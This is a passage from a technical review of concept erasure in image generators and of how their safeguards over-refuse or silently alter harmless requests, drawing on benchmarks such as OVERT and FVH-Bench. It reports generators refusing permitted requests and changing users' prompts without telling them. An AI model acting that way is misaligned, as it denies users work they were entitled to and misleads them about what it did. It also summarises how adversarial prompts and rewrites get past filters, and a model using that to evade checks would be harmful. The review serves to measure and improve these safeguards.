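They also measured an indirect recovery rate, which is how often a model draws the target from prompts that don't name it. They wrote these prompts from words that often accompany the target in training captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for horse. The original model drew the target from 58.7% of the prompts. The rate fell to 0.5% with SLD, 3.5% with STEREO, 9.0% with AdvUnlearn and 10.5% with UCE, but only to 24.5% with SEOT, which changes the prompt's embeddings during generation. The spread of UCE's results implies that almost all its recoveries came from one of the five targets. Castle adds little to these averages, because even the original model drew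 a castle from only 9.5% of the indirect prompts.

### Forgetting dogs but keeping labradors

The choice of neighbours makes the trade-off look harsher than it needs to be. The study's five neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. By SEE's standard, erasing "dog" should remove every one, so STEREO's 1.8% preservation would count as a success. Four of the seven neighbours of "horse" are also horses (pony, mare, stallion and foal).

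The same problem affects the erasure column. If an edited model generates a beagle for the prompt "dog", CLIP may label the image "beagle", and the image then counts as a successful erasure.

Castle is a fairer test because most of its neighbours are other kinds of building, such as palaces and cathedrals. SEOT erased 98.0% of castles and preserved 98.2% of the neighbours, while AdvUnlearn erased all castles and preserved 83.1% of the neighbours. Cat is also a fairly good test because four of its five neighbours are other species. AdvUnlearn erased every cat and preserved 72.4% of the neighbours. Erasure therefore does some damage to related concepts, but part of the reported conflict comes from tests that require a model to erase dogs but preserve labradors, which are dogs.

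κ predicts the damage only roughly. For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, preservation falls steadily from castle to dog as κ rises. ESD did best on dog, the target with the highest κ, and worst on bear. Averaged over ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff and STEREO, preservation was 67.5% for castle, 45.6% for bear and 58.4% for dog. Wang and colleagues also ran these four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car. The average declined from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, a much smaller difference than that between methods.

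Only ESD was tested on SDXL. It passed both thresholds for cat (99% erasure and 90.9% preservation) and castle (91% and 85.0%), even though κ was 0.65 for cat and 0.72 for castle. For dog, where κ was 0.92, erasure and preservation were both 77%.

ESD damaged neighbours far more on FLUX.1 Schnell. It erased 78% to 85% of the targets and kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbours, but at least 95% of the unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of κ because their substitute measure was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. They found no overlap between the same concepts in FLUX's T5 text encoder, so ESD can damage neighbours even when the text encoder separates them. These results don't show that newer models are harder to edit cleanly, since ESD trained different layers on each model, with different strengths.

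All the target concepts were objects. Neither the theorem nor the comparison has been tested on artists' styles, real people's faces or nudity, the concepts developers most often want to remove.

### Limiting which weights change: CPE and TRUST

Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) adds small trainable gates to the attention layers. Training uses one loss to suppress the target concept, an anchoring loss to preserve other concepts, and adversarial prompts. Because the gates are nonlinear, they can in principle respond strongly to "horse" and hardly at all to "donkey". A linear edit such as UCE's is less able to treat similar embeddings differently.

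Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, instead restrict training to the weights that matter most for the target. Their method, TRUST, repeats the following steps:

1. The model draws the target, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches the target's name.
2. The program calculates how much a small change in each cross-attention weight would change that score.
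3. It selects the weights whose influence lies more than two standard deviations above the average.
4. It trains only these weights for one step, and then makes a new selection.

SalUn also selects weights, but only once, before training. Mansi and colleagues observed that the important weights change as the model learns, so a fixed selection soon becomes outdated. The thirteen-method comparison supports this: SalUn and TRUST erased about equally well, but TRUST preserved 18 percentage points more of the neighbours. The two methods also train towards different goals, so TRUST's updated selection may not be the only reason for the difference.

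TRUST has two versions of the erasure loss. One penalises the number of selected weights, and the other makes the noise prediction less sensitive to them. The first version can't train the model as printed, because tiny changes in the weights don't change the count, so the penalty gives no gradient. An implementation would need a smooth substitute. Both versions add a preservation loss that uses 1,000 COCO photographs.

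Mansi and colleagues used TRUST to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adversarial prompts tailored to the edited model succeeded in 1.18% of cases, compared with 79.7% for the original model. They report that FID changed by only 0.016, but they measured quality only on ordinary COCO scenes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on objects, TRUST lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts. Their version selected whole attention heads instead of single weights, so the original method may do better.

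### Removing only what is specific to the target: AdaVD and CARE

AdaVD, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, leaves the weights alone and changes the cross-attention values during generation. If $t$ is the target's value and $v$ is the value of a token in the prompt, the program computes:

$$v' = v - \delta\, \frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\, t$$

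This subtracts the part of $v$ that points in the target's direction. The factor $\delta$ depends on how similar the two values are and is small for tokens unlike the target.

The target's direction can also contain features that other concepts need. Snoopy's value, for example, probably includes something common to all cartoon characters. CARE, which *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* introduced in July 2026, tries to leave such shared features in place. The developer chooses a few concepts to keep, and the program replaces $t$ in the fraction and in the subtraction with a new direction $d$:

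$$d = \left( \frac{1}{M} B^T B + \alpha I \right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the values of the $M$ kept concepts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between erasing and preserving. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that are strong in the kept concepts.

Suppose that values have only two numbers, one for "cartoon" and one for "Snoopy". Snoopy is (1, 1), Mickey Mouse is (1, 0), and Mickey is the only kept concept. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $d$ points in the direction (1, 3). If $\delta$ is 1 for both characters, the results are:

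| Value | After AdaVD | After CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Mickey Mouse (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.3) |

AdaVD removes Snoopy completely but also removes half of Mickey's cartoon features. CARE removes the part specific to Snoopy, slightly overshoots, and changes Mickey much less. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches (0, 1) and Mickey doesn't change. This only works if the target has something that the kept concepts lack. If Snoopy were also (1, 0), there would be no separate part to remove.

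On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE improved on AdaVD in most tests with a single target. Lower is better for both the CLIP score of the erased concept and the FID of the kept concept.

| Erased | CLIP score, AdaVD | CLIP score, CARE | Kept concept | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 20.28 | 19.42 | Mickey Mouse | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Van Gogh | 24.87 | 23.63 | Caravaggio | 6.84 | 4.80 |
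| Bruce Lee | 20.67 | 18.42 | Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |

CARE is weaker at erasing several characters at once. With Snoopy and Mickey as joint targets, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.57 to 19.93 with AdaVD, but only to 22.55 with CARE. Adding SpongeBob as a third target gave almost the same result for Mickey. The paper presents this as a trade-off in favour of preservation, but the trade-off is of little use when a developer has to remove Mickey.

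The detailed results also cast doubt on the single-target gains. When CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about half as much as when SpongeBob was the target. With AdaVD, the score was 27.25. Yet CARE had the better FID for SpongeBob, and his CLIP score was normal when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey. The single-target figures may contain an error, but until someone repeats the test, the low FID isn't enough to show that CARE preserves SpongeBob.

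The balance is also sensitive to $\alpha$. For Bruce Lee, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 left the CLIP score at about 30, so he was still recognisable, while 0.2 reduced it to 17.19. A developer should therefore check that the target is still erased after every change to $\alpha$. CARE takes 1.2 seconds to prepare and adds 0.7% to AdaVD's time per image.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also limits where in the picture the erasure acts. At each denoising step, a trial pass finds the locations that still pay attention to the target, and a second pass weakens the attention there:

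$$A' = (1 - G)\, A$$

$A$ is a location's attention to a target token, and $G$ is its total attention to all such tokens in the trial pass. If there is only one such token and it receives 0.8 of a location's attention, its share falls to 0.16. Where it receives 0.05, its share hardly changes. This protects the picture's background but requires an extra pass at every step.

### Choosing which related concepts to protect and test

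Preserving concepts closely related to the erased one can bring the erased concept back. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that adding similar concepts to the preserve set reduced the damage to them, but the erased concept gradually reappeared. CARE had the same problem. For Bruce Lee, preserving closely related concepts gave a CLIP score of 22.88 and an FID of 9.98 for Tom Cruise, compared with 17.19 and 6.53 for a more general set. It is therefore sensible to start with the related concepts users need most and test for the erased concept again after each addition.

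*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared synonyms, related concepts, broader categories, unrelated concepts and the empty prompt as replacements for the erased concept. Closely related concepts preserved the rest of the model best, while unrelated ones did no better than the empty prompt. To erase "horse", a developer may therefore do better to replace it with "donkey" than with "teapot", provided they also check that the model still generates recognizable donkeys.

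The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) compared changing only the target's own tokens with also changing the end-of-prompt marker. Leaving the marker unchanged seemed to disturb the background and people's poses less, so it is an easy option to try when the main subject is right but the scenery changes.

Before testing, the developer should write down which relatives belong to the target. Otherwise, one person may count a surviving pony as a leak and another may count it as good preservation. For "horse", the list could look like this:

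| Relation to the target | Examples | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of horse | Pony, foal, stallion | Usually gone |
| Similar animals | Donkey, zebra, mule | Still drawn correctly |
| Things that appear with horses | Saddle, jockey, stable | Still drawn, without a horse |
| Shared attributes | Brown cow, wooden cart | Still drawn, with the right colour or material |
| Unrelated things | Teapot, cactus, oboe | Unchanged |

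Estimating κ can help to find similar animals, and it requires only the original model and a few hundred pictures. The ranking of concepts by κ is more reliable than the exact values, since the value for castle falls from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.27 at step 25. This method also tests only the concepts that somebody thinks to include, so it would not have revealed the link between Pikachu and bananas. Testing a random sample of other concepts can reveal such unexpected effects. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the model got worse at generating "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) whichever concept the researchers erased.

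Developers should leave some neighbours out of the preserve set and use them only for testing. A developer who protects donkeys and zebras and then tests only those two won't learn whether the model can still generate mules. When a neighbour fails, comparing it with unrelated concepts helps to find the cause. If mules have disappeared but teapots look normal, a better preserve set or a more selective method may help. If the teapots have deteriorated as well, the edit is probably too strong.

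## Refusing or altering harmless requests

When a filter or output checker refuses a harmless request, users complain and researchers can count the refusal. Safety guidance and models with erased concepts always return an image, so their silent changes to harmless requests mostly go unrecorded. For example, a request for a nurse treating a bleeding hand may produce an image in which the hand is uninjured.

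Researchers test for over-refusal by giving a generator harmless prompts and counting how often it returns no image or a black one. A model with Safe Latent Diffusion would score close to 0% on these tests, however much it changed the pictures. To measure silent alteration, researchers would need harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a surgeon at work or a boxing match, and a list of what should appear in each image. They would generate images from each prompt with and without the safeguard, using the same starting noise, and have a person or a vision-language model check which listed items appear.

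Suppose that 100 prompts ask for a wound, and the original model draws it 80 times but the protected model draws it 30 times. The safeguard has then kept at least 50 users from getting something they asked for, even though the refusal rate is 0%. In-prompt retainability is a related measure, but it uses prompts that also name the target concept, whereas these prompts contain nothing that should be removed. Outsiders can't run the full test on a closed service such as ChatGPT because they can't switch off its safeguards.

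### OVERT: 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built the first large test of over-refusal in image generators. Its nine categories are individual privacy, organisations' confidential information, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. One prompt asks for James Bond's driving record, which would be private if he existed. The researchers made the 4,600 harmless prompts in four steps:

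1. They took questions from WildGuardMix, a collection for testing chatbots, that sound dangerous but are harmless. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these into image descriptions and wrote variations. For violence and discrimination the original questions were too mild, so Gemini wrote new prompts.
2. Gemini then judged every prompt, and the researchers dropped those it considered harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category. In every category, more than 92% of those that Gemini had passed were harmless.
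3. The researchers removed near-duplicates.
4. They gave each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough.

To create the 1,785 harmful prompts, Gemini rewrote a sample of the harmless ones, and the results went through similar checks. The selection in the last step makes the refusal rates far higher than ordinary users would experience.

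The table shows the averages over the nine categories. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the generator refuses, or if at least two of three vision-language models classify the image as harmless.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
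| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, and call this a fundamental trade-off. The figure apparently comes from 20 points, for five generators in each of four broad groups of categories. The five generators' averages in the table correlate at only 0.7. The DALL-E 3 API also did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so the developers of those two could have reduced one kind of error without increasing the other.

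OVERT excludes concept erasure and guidance on the grounds that these methods usually address one problem at a time. Its results therefore apply only to filters and checkers.

### How each safeguard shapes the mistakes

FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a checker that examines the finished image. At its strictest setting, it refused 86.5% of the harmless violence prompts and 97.0% of the harmful ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. For prompts about organisations' confidential information, the rates were only 3.0% and 5.1%. Confidential information is harder to recognise in an image than blood, because a picture of a document doesn't show whether its contents are confidential.

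DALL-E 3 adds a language model that reads the prompt, and its refusal rates in the same category differ. The API refused 76.8% of the harmful prompts and 22.0% of the harmless ones. The web version, which runs inside ChatGPT, refused 94% of the harmful prompts and 91% of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it uses the same filters with stricter rules for the general public. Imagen 3 filters both text and images, and refused 68.0% of the harmless prompts about sexual content, the highest rate in that category. Stable Diffusion 3.5's only safeguard was a separate checker with a fixed list of mostly sexual concepts. It refused almost nothing, and about 80% of the harmful prompts produced a harmful image.

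Two generators refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, a difference too large to be chance. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, but with only 100 prompts of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

Cheng and colleagues describe a generator that refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, but drew men in a warehouse marking such routes on a map. They see a possible critical flaw in the refusal mechanisms. OVERT's labels may also be part of the problem. They class crime as harmless in a clearly fictional setting, such as a game, and as harmful otherwise, yet the warehouse scene could come from any crime film. A picture of men standing round a map also contains little for an image checker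 to flag.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it, then send the new version to the generator. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts in the two categories below, and people judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning.

| | Sexual content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 66.2% | 44.0% |
| Refused by Imagen 3, before and after | 68.0% and 50.5% | 48.0% and 2.0% |
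| Refused by DALL-E 3 web, before and after | 36.5% and 7.0% | 74.0% and 3.0% |
| Refused by FLUX1.1 Pro, before and after | 62.0% and 41.9% | 72.5% and 46.0% |

Gemini rewrote prompts in two ways. Sometimes it added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which generally kept the meaning. Other times it replaced the sensitive word with something vaguer, which often changed what the picture would show. For illegal activities, the web version of DALL-E 3 nearly stopped refusing, but more than half of the rewritten prompts no longer matched what the user wanted. Unless the service shows users the new prompt, it is changing their requests without telling them instead of openly refusing, and this would count as a success on a refusal benchmark.

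Newer systems alter requests by design. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open model whose prompt rewriter can clean up unsafe requests before generation. In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana Pro often responds to an unsafe request with a milder picture, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks the request or lets the harmful content through. Nano Banana Pro's safe rate was 52%, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5.

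OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the generator's thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, was trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit images that break its rules, 6.7% of the thinking mode's images broke them before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. A milder picture may well be more useful than a refusal when a request is harmful. But a model trained to alter harmful requests can also alter a harmless one that it misreads, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often that happens.

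### What is known about current generators

Developers have since replaced all five generators in OVERT, and there appears to be no comparable test of their successors. The wrongful refusal rates OpenAI published in 2025 are for GPT-4o's older image generator. The company's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 cover only prompts meant to produce forbidden images. For the 2.5 model Sunburst, OpenAI reports 77.0% safe images, 21.9% blocked and 1.09% unsafe images shown. An image counted as safe may be close to what the user asked for or entirely different.

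The closest available figures for newer generators come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests overall and 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests. Some of the prompts contain stereotypes, so a refusal isn't always a mistake. But Nano Banana 2 also refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the refusals fall mainly on requests about particular groups of people.

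The other evidence consists of single cases. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The study also covered chat models, and some of the refusals it recorded disappeared when the researchers tried again or said the content was fictional. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the API for GPT Image 2 rejects prompts that ChatGPT accepts. With DALL-E 3, the web version was stricter, so developers can't assume that results from one way of using a model apply to another.

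### Low refusal without good judgement

A generator that rarely refuses may be good at recognising harmless requests, or it may fail to recognise harmful ones. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 current generators on requests for pictures that look ordinary but help somebody do harm, which they call functional visual harm. Examples are a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow, a forged record, and a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines.

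The 669 prompts cover five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence, and ten areas of risk, such as financial fraud. Language-model agents wrote and revised the prompts, and at least four out of five human reviewers had to approve each one. The 11 generators refused 2.45% of the prompts on average. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, yet more than 94% of its images scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful purpose. The average score across all generators was 4.46. Three language models scored the images, and their averages agreed closely with human ratings on 300 images (rank correlation of at least 0.89).

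Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99% of these requests, but returned no image for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The two studies used different prompts and may have counted refusals differently, but the large gap suggests that the model's safeguards respond more to sensitive subjects than to the harm an image could do.

Safety classifiers did poorly as well. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Given only the image, the classifiers found between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. The researchers then had the language model GPT-5.4 check, for each function, whether the image had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the image contributed to it, and whether anything in the context made it harmless. This method found 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of the harmless ones. A method that wrongly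 flags 1% of harmless images could still make no errors on a sample of 200, but the result is further evidence that catching more harm doesn't require refusing more harmless requests.

### Why broad removal changes harmless pictures

Refusals depend on a filter's judgement, but guidance can alter a harmless picture even when the prompt hasn't been judged unsafe. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, looked for the cause in the text encoder's embeddings. They collected 30 unsafe terms in each of the seven I2P categories and estimated how many independent directions the embeddings spread over. A single category needs about 22 and all seven together about 187, so the categories have little in common. A method such as SAFREE, which removes one shared set of unsafe directions from a prompt, therefore has to remove many directions to cover all seven categories.

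Harmless terms share some embedding directions with unsafe terms. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It recognised 94.5% of new unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones, but it flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from subjects such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports. Removing the unsafe directions also changed the embeddings of these terms more than those of ordinary terms, and removing more directions increased the damage. These measurements don't show how many pictures would visibly change, because they cover only embeddings, but they suggest that prompts about these subjects would be affected first.

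The remedy in *Keep It CALM* pairs each unsafe phrase with a harmless counterpart and compares the prompt with both. If no category of harm matches the prompt better than its harmless counterparts do, the method leaves the prompt and the generation unchanged. Otherwise, it moves only the unsafe tokens towards the harmless counterparts.

### SPOT: changing only the risky prompts

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, use the same principle on the text of the prompt. They first show how much a safeguard has to change. Let $G^*$ be the original generator, $G$ the protected one, and $u$ the average unsafety score, from 0 to 1, of the images for prompt $c$. Then:

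$$u(G \mid c) \ge u(G^* \mid c) - \text{TV}\big(G(\cdot \mid c),\, G^*(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two generators give to any set of images. If a prompt has an unsafety score of 0.40 and the developer wants at most 0.05, the total variation must be at least 0.35. For a prompt that already scores 0.05 or less, the minimum is zero, so safety doesn't require changing its pictures.

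SPOT approximates this ideal without changing the generator:

1. A language model proposes several rewrites of the prompt and estimates how unsafe each would be.
2. The program chooses the version with the lowest combined cost, and repeats the search a few times if the chosen version still seems too risky.
3. The generator draws the chosen version.
4. A vision-language model checks the picture. If it's too unsafe, the program starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

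The cost of replacing the prompt $c$ with $c'$ is:

$$J(c, c') = d(c, c') + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the sentence embeddings of the two prompts, $\hat{u}$ is the language model's estimate, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 2. An original prompt with an estimated risk of 0.60 scores 2 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 1.10. Safe rewrites at distances of 0.4 and 0.9 score 0.4 and 0.9, so the program picks the closer one, which has the lowest score. The original prompt is always among the candidates, and if its estimated risk is below $\tau$ it scores 0, so no rewrite can score lower.

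Lee and colleagues used 3,000 COCO captions as harmless requests. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the share of captions left unchanged by the methods that rewrite prompts.

| Method | Inappropriate images on I2P | Captions unchanged | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| SLD | 19% | – | 36.29 | 32.21 |
| UCE | 30% | – | 46.12 | 31.84 |
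| SAFREE | 9% | – | 37.87 | 31.99 |
| POSI | 15% | 25.9% | 34.26 | 28.49 |
| IPR | 8% | 54.9% | 37.78 | 30.10 |
| VALOR | 18% | 92.4% | 32.61 | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 6% | 97.7% | 32.46 | 33.36 |

SPOT has the lowest rate of inappropriate images and barely changes the metrics on harmless captions. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL are similar, but Lee and colleagues did not test any rectified-flow models.

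COCO captions are an easy test of whether SPOT leaves harmless prompts alone, because they describe things like kitchens and parked buses. SPOT still rewrote 2.3% of them, or 69 captions. Its rate for prompts about first-aid posters or war history could be much higher, and OVERT's prompts would be a good test of this. Small embedding distances also don't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning. Lee and colleagues admit that keeping it may be impossible when the unsafe part is the point of the request.

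On one set of unsafe prompts, SPOT used up all its attempts for 3.6% of them. In such cases it returns the last picture, even though that picture failed the check. A product would do better to refuse openly. SPOT also returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, so a developer could show users what it changed.

### Who decides what is harmless

Schramowski and colleagues offer Safe Latent Diffusion at several strengths because a professional artist and a 4-year-old child have different needs. Users also differ in which content they need. A medical illustrator needs blood and a life-drawing teacher needs nudity, but neither needs the other eighteen or so terms on the standard list. Turning down the strength weakens the protection against every term, so for these users it makes more sense to remove the term they need from the list and keep the guidance strong.

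People also disagree about whether the same picture is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had favoured images that trained safety raters disagreed about, so people would agree more about ordinary pictures.

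The differences between groups were real but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Most of the disagreement must therefore be within the groups, so a separate safety setting for each group would not resolve it.

A company that relies only on experts' judgements can also allow images that many users find harmful and block others that they would accept. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a varied group of raters objected to images with social biases that experts had rated as safe, but accepted some violent images that experts had rated as unsafe.

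In practice, the company that releases an image generator decides which requests it refuses. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, its head of model behaviour explained the rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy is offensive. OpenAI moved from refusing whole sensitive subjects towards preventing real-world harm. It also let people opt out of being depicted and kept stricter rules for users under 18.

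A measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the company's content rules. OVERT treats educational use of copyrighted works as harmless, so a company that forbids all such pictures will seem to over-refuse when it follows its own policy. Cheng and colleagues show how to adapt the test by changing the instructions for writing prompts. For a company that allows only works by dead authors, the new prompts cover works such as *Hamlet* and Van Gogh's paintings instead of video game assets. A developer with both a children's app and a tool for artists could write a policy for each, generate a separate set of harmless prompts from each policy, and use each set to check for both refusals and altered pictures.
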